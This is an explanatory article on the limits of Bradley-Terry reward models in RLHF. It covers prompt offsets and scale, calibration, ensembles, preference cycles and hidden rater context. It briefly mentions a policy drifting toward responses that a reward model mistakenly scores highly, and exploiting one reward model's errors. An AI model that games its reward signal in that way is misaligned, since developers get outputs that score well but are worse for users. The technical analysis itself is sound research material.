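# The limits of Bradley-Terry reward models in RLHF: calibration across prompts

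## How human comparisons become a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a score to any response to any prompt. They then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Most reward models learn scores from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians had long used to rank sports teams.

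Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, but developers average the reward model's scores across prompts and may set one cutoff for all of them. A reward model can predict choices within each prompt very well and still be poor at comparing responses to different prompts.

### From choices to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one with the better behaviour. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip.

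Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual case for collecting comparisons. Nobody can write complex human values directly into a reward function, but people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily. Scores out of ten would carry more information than a choice between two answers, but raters would need a shared standard. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked visitors to their public website to vote between two chatbot responses because they could not easily hold so many people to one grading rubric.

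*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard example for language models, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked between four and nine responses, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train the reward model, a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word.

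Finally the language model itself went through reinforcement learning. In this role researchers call it the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy received a random customer prompt and wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring responses more likely. Leaving aside an extra term that preserved the model's skill at predicting ordinary text, PPO maximised the average, over prompts and responses, of

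r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the score, π the policy and π₀ the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The term with the coefficient β is the KL penalty. It grows as the policy becomes more likely than its starting model to write y, which limits how far the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. After this training, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

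A simpler use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which a developer samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, while PPO maximises an average of scores from different prompts.

### The formula and its loss

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined:

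P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A competitor three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so reward modelling works with the logarithm of strength, r = log s. Substituting s = exp(r), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r₁), gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores enter only through r₁ − r₂, the reward gap. Solved for the gap, the formula makes it equal to the log odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)). Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt (a prompt offset) therefore changes no prediction.

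To fit the scores, developers look for the reward model under which the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. For a single comparison that leaves

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

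A Bradley-Terry reward model is a form of logistic regression. In the common design Lambert describes, the language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, and a small final layer computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. The difference between two responses' scores is then w · (h₁ − h₂), so the regression's input is h₁ − h₂ and its outcome is which response won. Unlike in ordinary logistic regression, training also changes the network that produces h. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences".

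Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the higher-scoring response. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if a rater chooses that response, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the other.

Now suppose that 73% of raters really do prefer the first response. The average loss over many raters depends on the gap that the model assigns:

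| Reward gap | Predicted preference | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if not | Average loss when 73% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.66 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

The average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0, where the prediction matches the raters' behaviour. A wider gap lowers the loss a little on the majority's choices and raises it a lot on the minority's. So with many judgements of the same pair, training moves the gap towards the log odds of the human choices. With only one judgement per pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the other's, so the pair alone sets no limit on the gap. The limit comes from raters' choices on similar pairs, which the network must fit with the same weights.

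### What the formula assumes about raters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out what must be true of raters for the formula to hold. They assume that every response to a given prompt has a fixed utility, a true value that is the same for all raters. Each rater perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and always chooses the response that then looks better. All the randomness in the data therefore comes from which rater was given the pair. They also assume that, across raters, the difference between the biases towards the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve.

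A rater picks y₁ when r₁ + b₁ exceeds r₂ + b₂, or equivalently when b₂ − b₁ is less than the reward gap r₁ − r₂. Since b₂ − b₁ follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that it is less than any value z is σ(z). Setting z to the reward gap gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model that, in this setting, makes the differences in bias follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, so the normal cumulative curve replaces σ. The two models give similar probabilities for moderate gaps. When the curves have the same spread, a gap that gives 73% under Bradley-Terry gives about 71% under Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues attribute the logistic version's popularity to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

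The model's other assumptions about raters are stronger than its choice of curve. It assumes that raters' biases have the same spread for every prompt, so that they disagree no more about a poem than about an arithmetic problem, which is hard to believe. It also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap in utility between two responses widens, whereas real people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95%. Finally, giving each response a fixed utility rules out circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

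Raters disagree often enough for these details to matter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced the training data, all of whom had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, that rate would imply that they split about 84 to 16 on each pair, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

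### Ranking chatbots and scoring responses

Many followers of AI know the Bradley-Terry formula from chatbot leaderboards, where it is easier to apply. On the website that Chiang and colleagues built, a visitor enters any prompt and votes between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The competitors are the chatbots, and each gets one score that summarises its performance over all prompts. Sun and colleagues report 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. By 18 November 2026, the leaderboard of the site, now called Arena (2026), showed 9,191,536 votes across 422 models, or roughly 44,000 matches per model.

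In reward modelling, the competitors are individual responses, each tied to its prompt, and each response typically appears in only one comparison. N responses therefore give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N, so there are too few comparisons to estimate each response's score separately. Such scores would also be of little use, because the policy will write new responses that no rater has seen.

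Sports analysts can predict the strength of a team that has not yet played from traits such as its line-up or funding. A reward model similarly scores new responses from their text, using one learned function of prompt and response rather than a stored score for each response. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a network trained on enough comparisons recovers the true differences in reward between responses. Their error bound is loosest where people almost always choose the same response, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large error in the reward difference. The guarantee also holds only if the network's representation of the text contains whatever the raters cared about.

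The shortage of data was less severe for InstructGPT, because labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which put each response in three to eight comparisons. But those comparisons all came from one labelling task. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into the data set as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

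The two settings differ in which items are compared as well as in the quantity of data. Any two chatbots in the arena have either been compared directly or can be linked through a chain of shared opponents, which puts all of them on one scale. Raters never compare responses to different prompts, so no such chain links those responses. The early work on robots and games was closer to the arena in this respect, because Christiano and colleagues' raters generally compared clips that began from different states.

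### Two meanings of calibration

When people call a reward model "well calibrated", they may mean either of two properties, and a model can have one without the other.

Probability calibration means that a model's predicted preference probabilities match how often people make those choices. If a model is calibrated, people choose the favoured response in 73% of the pairs for which it predicts a 73% preference, and the match holds at other percentages too. Calibration requires more than ranking responses correctly. Sun and colleagues observe that Bradley-Terry training aims at correct probabilities as well as correct order, which may be the harder problem, and that correct order alone is enough to pick the best response.

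*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) includes a test of this kind, covering the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, the benchmark provides four candidate responses and marks which is correct. The paper reports results for the ten best-calibrated models, so the results somewhat overstate how well calibrated the models are as a group. Because the benchmark uses correct answers instead of human votes, the test measures something slightly different from agreement with human choices.

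Cross-prompt comparability means that a higher score indicates a better response even when the two responses answer different prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not enforce it. For example, one person might ask how long to boil an egg and get two correct answers, one clear and one rambling, which the reward model scores at 2.0 and 1.0. Another might ask for a birthday message to an aunt and get two that use the wrong name, one slightly warmer than the other, which the model scores at 6.0 and 5.0. In each case, 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, exactly the rate the model predicts. Its probability calibration on these pairs is perfect, yet it scores both birthday messages above both correct answers about eggs. A developer who discarded every response scoring below 4.0 would keep the messages with the wrong name and lose the correct answers.

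A reward model's scores can be perfectly comparable across prompts and still predict the wrong preference rates. Multiplying every score by three keeps all responses in the same order, both within and between prompts. But a gap of 1.0 becomes 3.0, so the model now predicts a 95% preference where only 73% of people agree.

Common descriptions of reward models blur this distinction. Lambert describes the output as a probability that an input is "of high quality", though the derivation in the same chapter yields a probability only for a pair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models for fast decisions, says that a single score has no probabilistic meaning in itself, and that uses such as safety filters need an additional layer to convert scores into calibrated probabilities. That advice works only if scores are already comparable across prompts, or if the added layer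 takes account of the prompt. If the layer used the same rising curve for every prompt, the messages to Barbara would still rank above the answers about eggs.

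## What comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so Bradley-Terry training does not prevent a reward model from scoring two bad birthday messages above two correct answers about eggs. The gap between rewards for the same prompt does depend on the raters' choices, but it measures how consistently raters prefer one response, not how much better that response is.

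### Adding a constant to every score for a prompt

Take a reward model r and any function C of the prompt. C might be the prompt's length in words, or 5 for cooking questions and −3 for everything else. Define a second reward model:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the new reward gap is

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

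The loss on a comparison depends on the scores only through this gap, so r and r′ give the same loss on every comparison in the data, whatever the raters chose. Their total losses are therefore identical, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind cannot help to choose between them.

The converse also holds. Suppose r and r′ predict the same preference for every pair of responses to every prompt. The logistic function always rises, so equal predictions mean equal gaps. Now fix one response y₀ to a prompt x. For any other response y, the equality of the gaps rearranges to

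r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the two models' scores differ by a constant for that prompt. Even if we knew exactly how people choose between responses to each prompt, we could determine the scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent. They note that this also holds for the Plackett-Luce loss, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several responses, so asking raters to rank nine responses instead of two still doesn't distinguish between the functions.

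For a numerical example, suppose raters split 3 to 1 between two responses to prompt A, and 9 to 1 between two responses to prompt B. The best-fitting gaps are the log odds, log 3 = 1.10 and log 9 = 2.20. Here are two reward models with those gaps:

| Response | Raters choosing it | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A, other | 25% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
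| B, preferred | 90% | 2.20 | −7.80 |
| B, other | 10% | 0.00 | −10.00 |

Model 2 gives the same scores as model 1, except that both scores for prompt B are 10 lower. The average loss is 0.56 on prompt A and 0.33 on prompt B under both models, and no other scores fit these votes better. But a developer who kept the two highest-scoring of the four responses would get different data depending on the model. With model 1, the developer would keep the preferred response to each prompt. With model 2, the developer would keep both responses to prompt A, including the one that three in four raters rejected, and nothing from prompt B.

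### The comparison graph

A comparison graph has a dot for each response and a line between any two responses that a rater has compared. The graph is connected if a chain of lines joins any two dots. Fang and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry scores have a unique solution when the graph is connected and one extra rule, such as making all scores sum to zero, fixes their overall level. The arena's chatbots form a connected graph.

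The graph for a reward model's training data has at least one separate piece per prompt, and the scores in each piece can all shift by the same amount, independently of the other pieces, without changing the gaps between them. A data set with one pair for each of 10,000 prompts contains 20,000 responses but only 10,000 gaps, so 10,000 levels remain free. Requiring all the scores to sum to zero removes one of them. InstructGPT's longer rankings gave three to eight independent gaps per prompt, but its roughly 33,000 prompts still left roughly 33,000 levels free. Only a judgement that involves responses to two different prompts could join their pieces.

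This count treats every score as a separate number. In practice one network computes all the scores, which Sun and colleagues give as a reason why the classical theory does not carry over directly. Each prompt's level cannot be set independently, because the same weights produce the scores for every prompt. With no comparisons between prompts, only these shared weights determine one prompt's level relative to another's.

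A toy reward model with two inputs shows how they do it. One input is 1 if the response contains a factual error and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 if the prompt is about cooking and 0 otherwise. The score is

r = −2 × (error) + u × (cooking)

Two responses to the same prompt have the same value for "cooking", so its weight u cancels from the difference between their scores. The loss therefore doesn't depend on u, and training leaves u at its initial value. The weight of −2 on errors does affect these differences, so it can be learned in training, and it applies to all prompts alike. A correct answer about eggs will outscore a birthday message with an error if u is near zero but not if u is −10, although no rater ever compared the two.

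Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal force. If the network could adjust each score separately, the pair's average would stay the same. But a real network uses the same weights to score other responses and prompts, so the levels move as a side effect.

Wu and colleagues conclude from the offset result that one should avoid directly comparing responses to different prompts. They are right that the loss doesn't guarantee such comparisons are meaningful, since shifting all the rewards for one prompt by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. But a trained network's levels need not be random. Its architecture, its starting weights and what it learned about errors on other prompts may still make sensible levels more likely, though experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

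### What the size of a gap means

Prompt scale is a different problem. Multiplying a prompt's reward gaps by a constant changes the loss, so enough votes determine the size of each gap, but not how much of it comes from the quality of the responses and how much from the consistency of the raters.

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the missing quantity explicit. In a chess rating system, each player's performance varies from game to game around a fixed level of skill, and the chance of winning depends on the difference in skill relative to that variation. For responses, the variation comes from how hard they are to judge. Written with the logistic function, the preference probability becomes

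P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (r₁ − r₂) / s )

where s is the amount of noise in the judgement. Standard reward modelling sets s to 1 for every pair. The gap that it fits is then really the quality difference divided by the noise.

The gaps on prompts A and B are 1.10 and 2.20, but the quality difference on B is twice as large only if the raters are equally noisy on both prompts. If the noise is 3 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, the quality differences are 3.30 and 2.20, and the larger difference belongs to prompt A. A large improvement in an essay that people find hard to judge can produce the same votes as a small improvement in a sum that everyone can check.

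Sun compares the usual practice to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck decides many hands of poker, so a much stronger player may win only slightly more than half the time. In chess, the same winning rate would suggest a much smaller difference in skill. A rating system based only on wins and losses would show the same difference in points in both cases.

Sun suggests that learning a second function to estimate the noise might help, because the reward model could then represent some responses as harder to judge than others. But multiplying all the quality scores and noise levels for one prompt by the same factor leaves every ratio, and so every prediction, unchanged, which means that choices within the prompt cannot determine that factor. The noise estimate therefore needs more information, or an assumption such as equal noise on prompts of the same type.

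Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar result from a model of raters with limited time and concentration. The log odds of a choice are

log odds = η + β × Δ

Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after carefully considering all the relevant information, β (unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient) measures how much attention the comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. If β is the same for every comparison and η is zero, the fitted scores are the careful judgements multiplied by one constant. If β varies, a gap near zero may mean that the two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that raters rarely notice, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise fluent medical answer. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden".

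Choice probabilities cannot separate the two explanations. Even with η fixed at zero, any quality scores that put each pair in the order most raters chose will reproduce the votes exactly if each pair's β is set to its observed log odds divided by its quality difference. If η may also vary from pair to pair, any quality scores can fit the votes, including ones that reverse the majority's choices.

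Raters' default preferences can also enter the scores without making the model fit worse. Suppose careful judgement favours response 1 by 1.0 in log odds, but raters' attention is 0.5, which halves that effect, and they have a default liking of 0.8 for response 2's tidy formatting. The log odds for response 1 are then 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so only 43% of raters choose it. If raters like that format equally in every comparison, a Bradley-Terry model can match their choice rates exactly, and it will score the tidier but worse response higher.

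More labels help only to the extent that raters notice the difference between the responses. Xing shows that when raters' attention (β) is low, the number of labels needed to learn which response is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), where Δ is how much better it is. Cutting attention to a tenth therefore requires a hundred times as many labels. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough.

### One label, or a unanimous vote

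The examples so far assumed many votes on each pair, but most pairs in a training set get only one. A single vote by itself sets no limit on the gap g. The slope of the loss, −σ(−g), is negative for every g, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimizes it. The same is true when ten raters all agree, because the observed share is still 100% and the log odds of 100% are infinite.

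Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. Finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. An unbeaten item violates this condition, and with two responses and one label, one response is always unbeaten.

Their remedies are a prior belief about the scores or a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared scores to the loss. For a single pair with one label, the best scores are then equal and opposite, and the gap satisfies σ(−g) = λg. Solving this equation for three values of λ gives:

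| Penalty weight λ | Fitted gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |

The rater did the same thing in all three rows. Regularisation makes the gap finite, but for an isolated pair the developer's choice of λ determines its size.

Label smoothing is another way to limit the gap. The developer sets the target probability that the chosen response is preferred to, say, 95% rather than 100%, so the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this target is the same for every input. The target gap is 2.94 both for a pair that would have split a large panel 55 to 45 and for a pair that everyone would have judged the same way. A variant called label relaxation accepts any prediction within a range, so the model can be somewhat more confident about easy pairs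 than hard ones.

In a neural reward model, raters' choices on similar pairs also limit the reward gap between two responses. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that standard RLHF relies entirely on generalising across pairs to learn how strong a preference is, because each label records only which response the rater preferred. When raters choose the same way on all the similar pairs, the gap again depends on the penalties, the length of training and the network.

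### Centring the scores, and why ensembles need it

The ridge penalty also fixed the level of the pair, by making its two scores add up to zero. A small identity explains why:

r₁² + r₂² = ½(r₁ + r₂)² + ½(r₁ − r₂)²

The penalty therefore contains one part that fixes the level and another that shrinks the gap. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use only the part that fixes the level. For each training pair, their loss becomes

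loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) + η( r(chosen) + r(rejected) )²

where η is here a small positive weight. Any gap is possible with a sum of zero, so for an isolated pair the extra term settles the offset and leaves the gap alone. Prompt A's scores become 0.55 and −0.55, and prompt B's become 1.10 and −1.10.

Eisenstein and colleagues needed this because they combined several reward models into an ensemble. The aim was to stop a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes, and a cautious way to combine scores is to take the lowest or the median. Both rules assume that the models' scores share a level. Suppose three reward models score a good response and an off-topic one, and only model 1 gets the order wrong:

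| | Good, raw | Off-topic, raw | Good, centred | Off-topic, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Model 3 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 10.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Median | 11.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Minimum | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.7 | 1.9 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

With raw scores, the minimum always comes from model 1, which has the lowest offset, so the other two models have no influence and the ensemble picks the off-topic response. The raw median is model 2's score. It gives the right answer here, but would have given the wrong one if the faulty model had had the middle offset. Subtracting the standard deviation, which is meant to penalise disagreement, also fails, because most of the apparent disagreement comes from the offsets. After centring, every rule picks the good response.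 The mean picks it with or without centring, because the average of the models' offsets is the same for every response to the prompt.

Besides their offsets, the models differed in how they ranked responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with different random seeds. On data like their training data, the preference-trained models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. An offset cannot cause this disagreement, since it never changes the order of responses to a prompt. Ensembles made the policies more robust but did not help where all the members shared the same error.

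The penalty gives different models a common convention for zero, but it does not recover the true level of each prompt. Suppose both responses to prompt A are excellent and both responses to prompt B are poor. Centring gives the weaker excellent response −0.55 and the stronger poor response 1.10, so a poor response outranks an excellent one. Zero now means roughly "typical of the training responses to this prompt", so it depends on which model wrote those responses. If a developer replaced them with much better ones, the same text could fall from above zero to below it. Centring may even remove useful information. In the toy model with a weight of −2 on errors, two responses that both contain an error should score low, but the penalty pushes their scores back towards zero.

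Reward models trained on absolute judgements of single responses do not have this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their factual-consistency models that way and could combine them without adjustment.

Developers also use the penalty outside ensembles. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies it to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and credits it with separating good responses from bad ones more clearly, citing a plot of well-separated scores. Some separation is expected there, because centring places each pair's winner above zero and its loser below. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops an image and text reward model, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default training. A test that only counts correct choices within a prompt would give little reason to include it, because adding the same offset to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change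 the result.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also removes scale. It trains software-engineering agents partly on the policy's own comparisons of its attempts at a task. Because the fitted Bradley-Terry scores describe only relative preferences within a task, it standardises them among attempts with the same outcome, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Scores of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 then become identical to scores of 10, 0 and −10. This keeps a task with wide score gaps from dominating, but it also magnifies trivial differences between near-identical attempts. A further step shrinks standardised scores close to zero, but it treats those two sets of scores identically too.

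### Which uses depend on offset and scale

Best-of-n sampling and labelling pairs require only the order of scores within a prompt, and adding an offset or multiplying by a positive scale factor does not change that order. But a developer who keeps only the pairs with a wide score gap also relies on the scale, and will tend to keep pairs from prompts on which raters agree.

In policy training, an offset adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best, although Wu and colleagues show that it can change the updates PPO makes during training. Scale does change the best policy, because doubling every reward gap for a prompt has the same effect as halving the coefficient β of the KL penalty for that prompt. Training therefore pushes the policy further from its starting point on prompts where raters agree, whether or not the responses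 to those prompts differ more in quality.

Filtering and thresholds compare scores across prompts, so they depend on both the offset and the scale of each prompt's scores. So does routing, if a system sends a prompt to a stronger model whenever the weaker model's answer scores below a cutoff. If the system instead uses the difference between the two models' scores, the offset cancels, but the result still depends on the scale.

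In the table, the rows for ensembles refer to offsets and scales that differ between the member models.

| Use | What the scores decide | Does an offset change the result? | Does scale change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which response to a prompt to keep | No | No |
| Labelling pairs | Which of two responses to a prompt wins | No | Only if the size of the gap also counts |
| Policy training | How far to favour some responses over others | Not the best policy, but possibly PPO's updates | Yes |
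| Filtering a dataset | Which responses to keep across many prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds | Whether a response passes a common cutoff | Yes | Yes |
| Routing on one score | Whether a prompt needs a stronger model | Yes | Yes |
| Routing on a gap | Whether the stronger model's answer is worth its cost | No | Yes |
| Ensemble using the mean | Which response to a prompt ranks highest | No | Yes, since members with wider gaps count for more |
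| Ensemble using the minimum or median | Which response to a prompt ranks highest | Yes | Yes |

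## Preferences that no single score can represent

Comparisons within a prompt do not determine the prompt offset, because many sets of scores fit them equally well. Sometimes, though, no set of scores fits, even with unlimited votes on every pair of responses to the prompt, because one number per response cannot reproduce the pattern of votes.

### A cycle from three consistent raters

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three raters and three responses, here called A, B and C:

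| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

To match these majorities, A would have to outscore B, B outscore C, and C outscore A, which is impossible. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, express the conflict in log odds. Two-thirds of the raters agree on each pair, so every reward gap should be log 2 = 0.69, and the three gaps should add up to 2.08. But for any three scores

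(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% preference for every pair. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that predicted the true two-thirds preference would reach 0.64. A developer watching only the loss could easily miss such a small difference.

Preferences can be inconsistent with the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model requires 90% to prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no set of scores matches all three rates, even though the majority preferences rank A first, B second and C third.

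Counting parameters shows how restrictive the Bradley-Terry model is. As Fang and colleagues explain, n responses have n(n−1)/2 pair probabilities, each of which could in principle take any value, but the model has only n − 1 free score differences. Three responses have 3 probabilities and 2 score differences, while nine have 36 and 8. Two responses have one of each, so the model can always fit a single pair. A data set with one pair per prompt therefore can't directly reveal a preference cycle.

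A larger network does not remove the problem. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from a representation too coarse to distinguish responses, and it shrinks as the representation gets richer. The second comes from preferences that no scores can fit, and it tends to grow, because a richer representation reveals preference cycles that a coarser one hides. In their experiments, which included people's joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. But if each richer representation contains the coarser ones, as their theory assumes, a larger model can always match a smaller one's scores. The lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise with size, so any rise must come from imperfect fitting.

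### Scores that depend on the sampling policy

When the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log odds that raters prefer one to the other, however often each response appears in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that when the model does not fit, the gaps depend on those frequencies. If the best-fitting scores for a policy get some pair's probability wrong, there is another policy that produces the same responses in different proportions and leads to different gaps, even with unlimited data.

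The proof uses the fact that, under the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, each response's predicted win rate against responses sampled from the policy equals its true win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they beat samples from the current policy.

Applied to the cycle, with scores set to add up to zero, this gives:

| Share of A, B and C in the samples | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
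|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.24 | −0.24 | 0 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | −0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10%, 45%, 45% | 0 | 0.24 | −0.24 |

The raters are the same in every row. When C is rare, A mostly meets B, which it usually beats, so A scores highest and B lowest. If the developer trains the policy on those scores until it rarely writes B, then collects new comparisons and refits the reward model, C scores highest and A lowest. Another round makes A rare and B the highest scorer, and a third makes C rare again, which restores the original ranking. The policy can go through this cycle repeatedly without getting any better.

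Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who alternate between data collection and policy training must retrain the reward model each time. A pairwise reward model, which takes both responses as input, estimates the probability for each pair separately, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimates don't depend on the sampling policy. With limited data, it still predicts better on the kinds of pairs that are common in its training data.

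### Raters with different purposes

The cycle arose because the reward model's input did not identify the rater who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the rater's identity, values and income, and the instructions the rater received.

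They prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one each time a voter ranks a rival lower. For a response, the equivalent is its average chance of beating the other responses. Munos and colleagues' result uses the same quantity when the policy writes every response equally often.

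A Borda count can rank one response above another that a majority of raters prefer. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The best-fitting scores put B above A and predict that 58% of raters prefer B, when 60% prefer A. This happens even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. If the developer removed C from the data, A would score higher than B.

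Hidden context can also do harm when the scores fit the preference data perfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of benefit from the information, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units, the average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. But 80% of votes go against mentioning the grant. A perfectly calibrated reward model predicts that 80% preference, so it scores the response that mentions the grant 1.39 lower, even though that response is more beneficial on average.

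Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's value.

Their proposed method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

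Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ is the normal cumulative curve. A large s marks a response about which raters disagree. A second version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A cautious developer can then judge a response by a low percentile of its range instead of the average.

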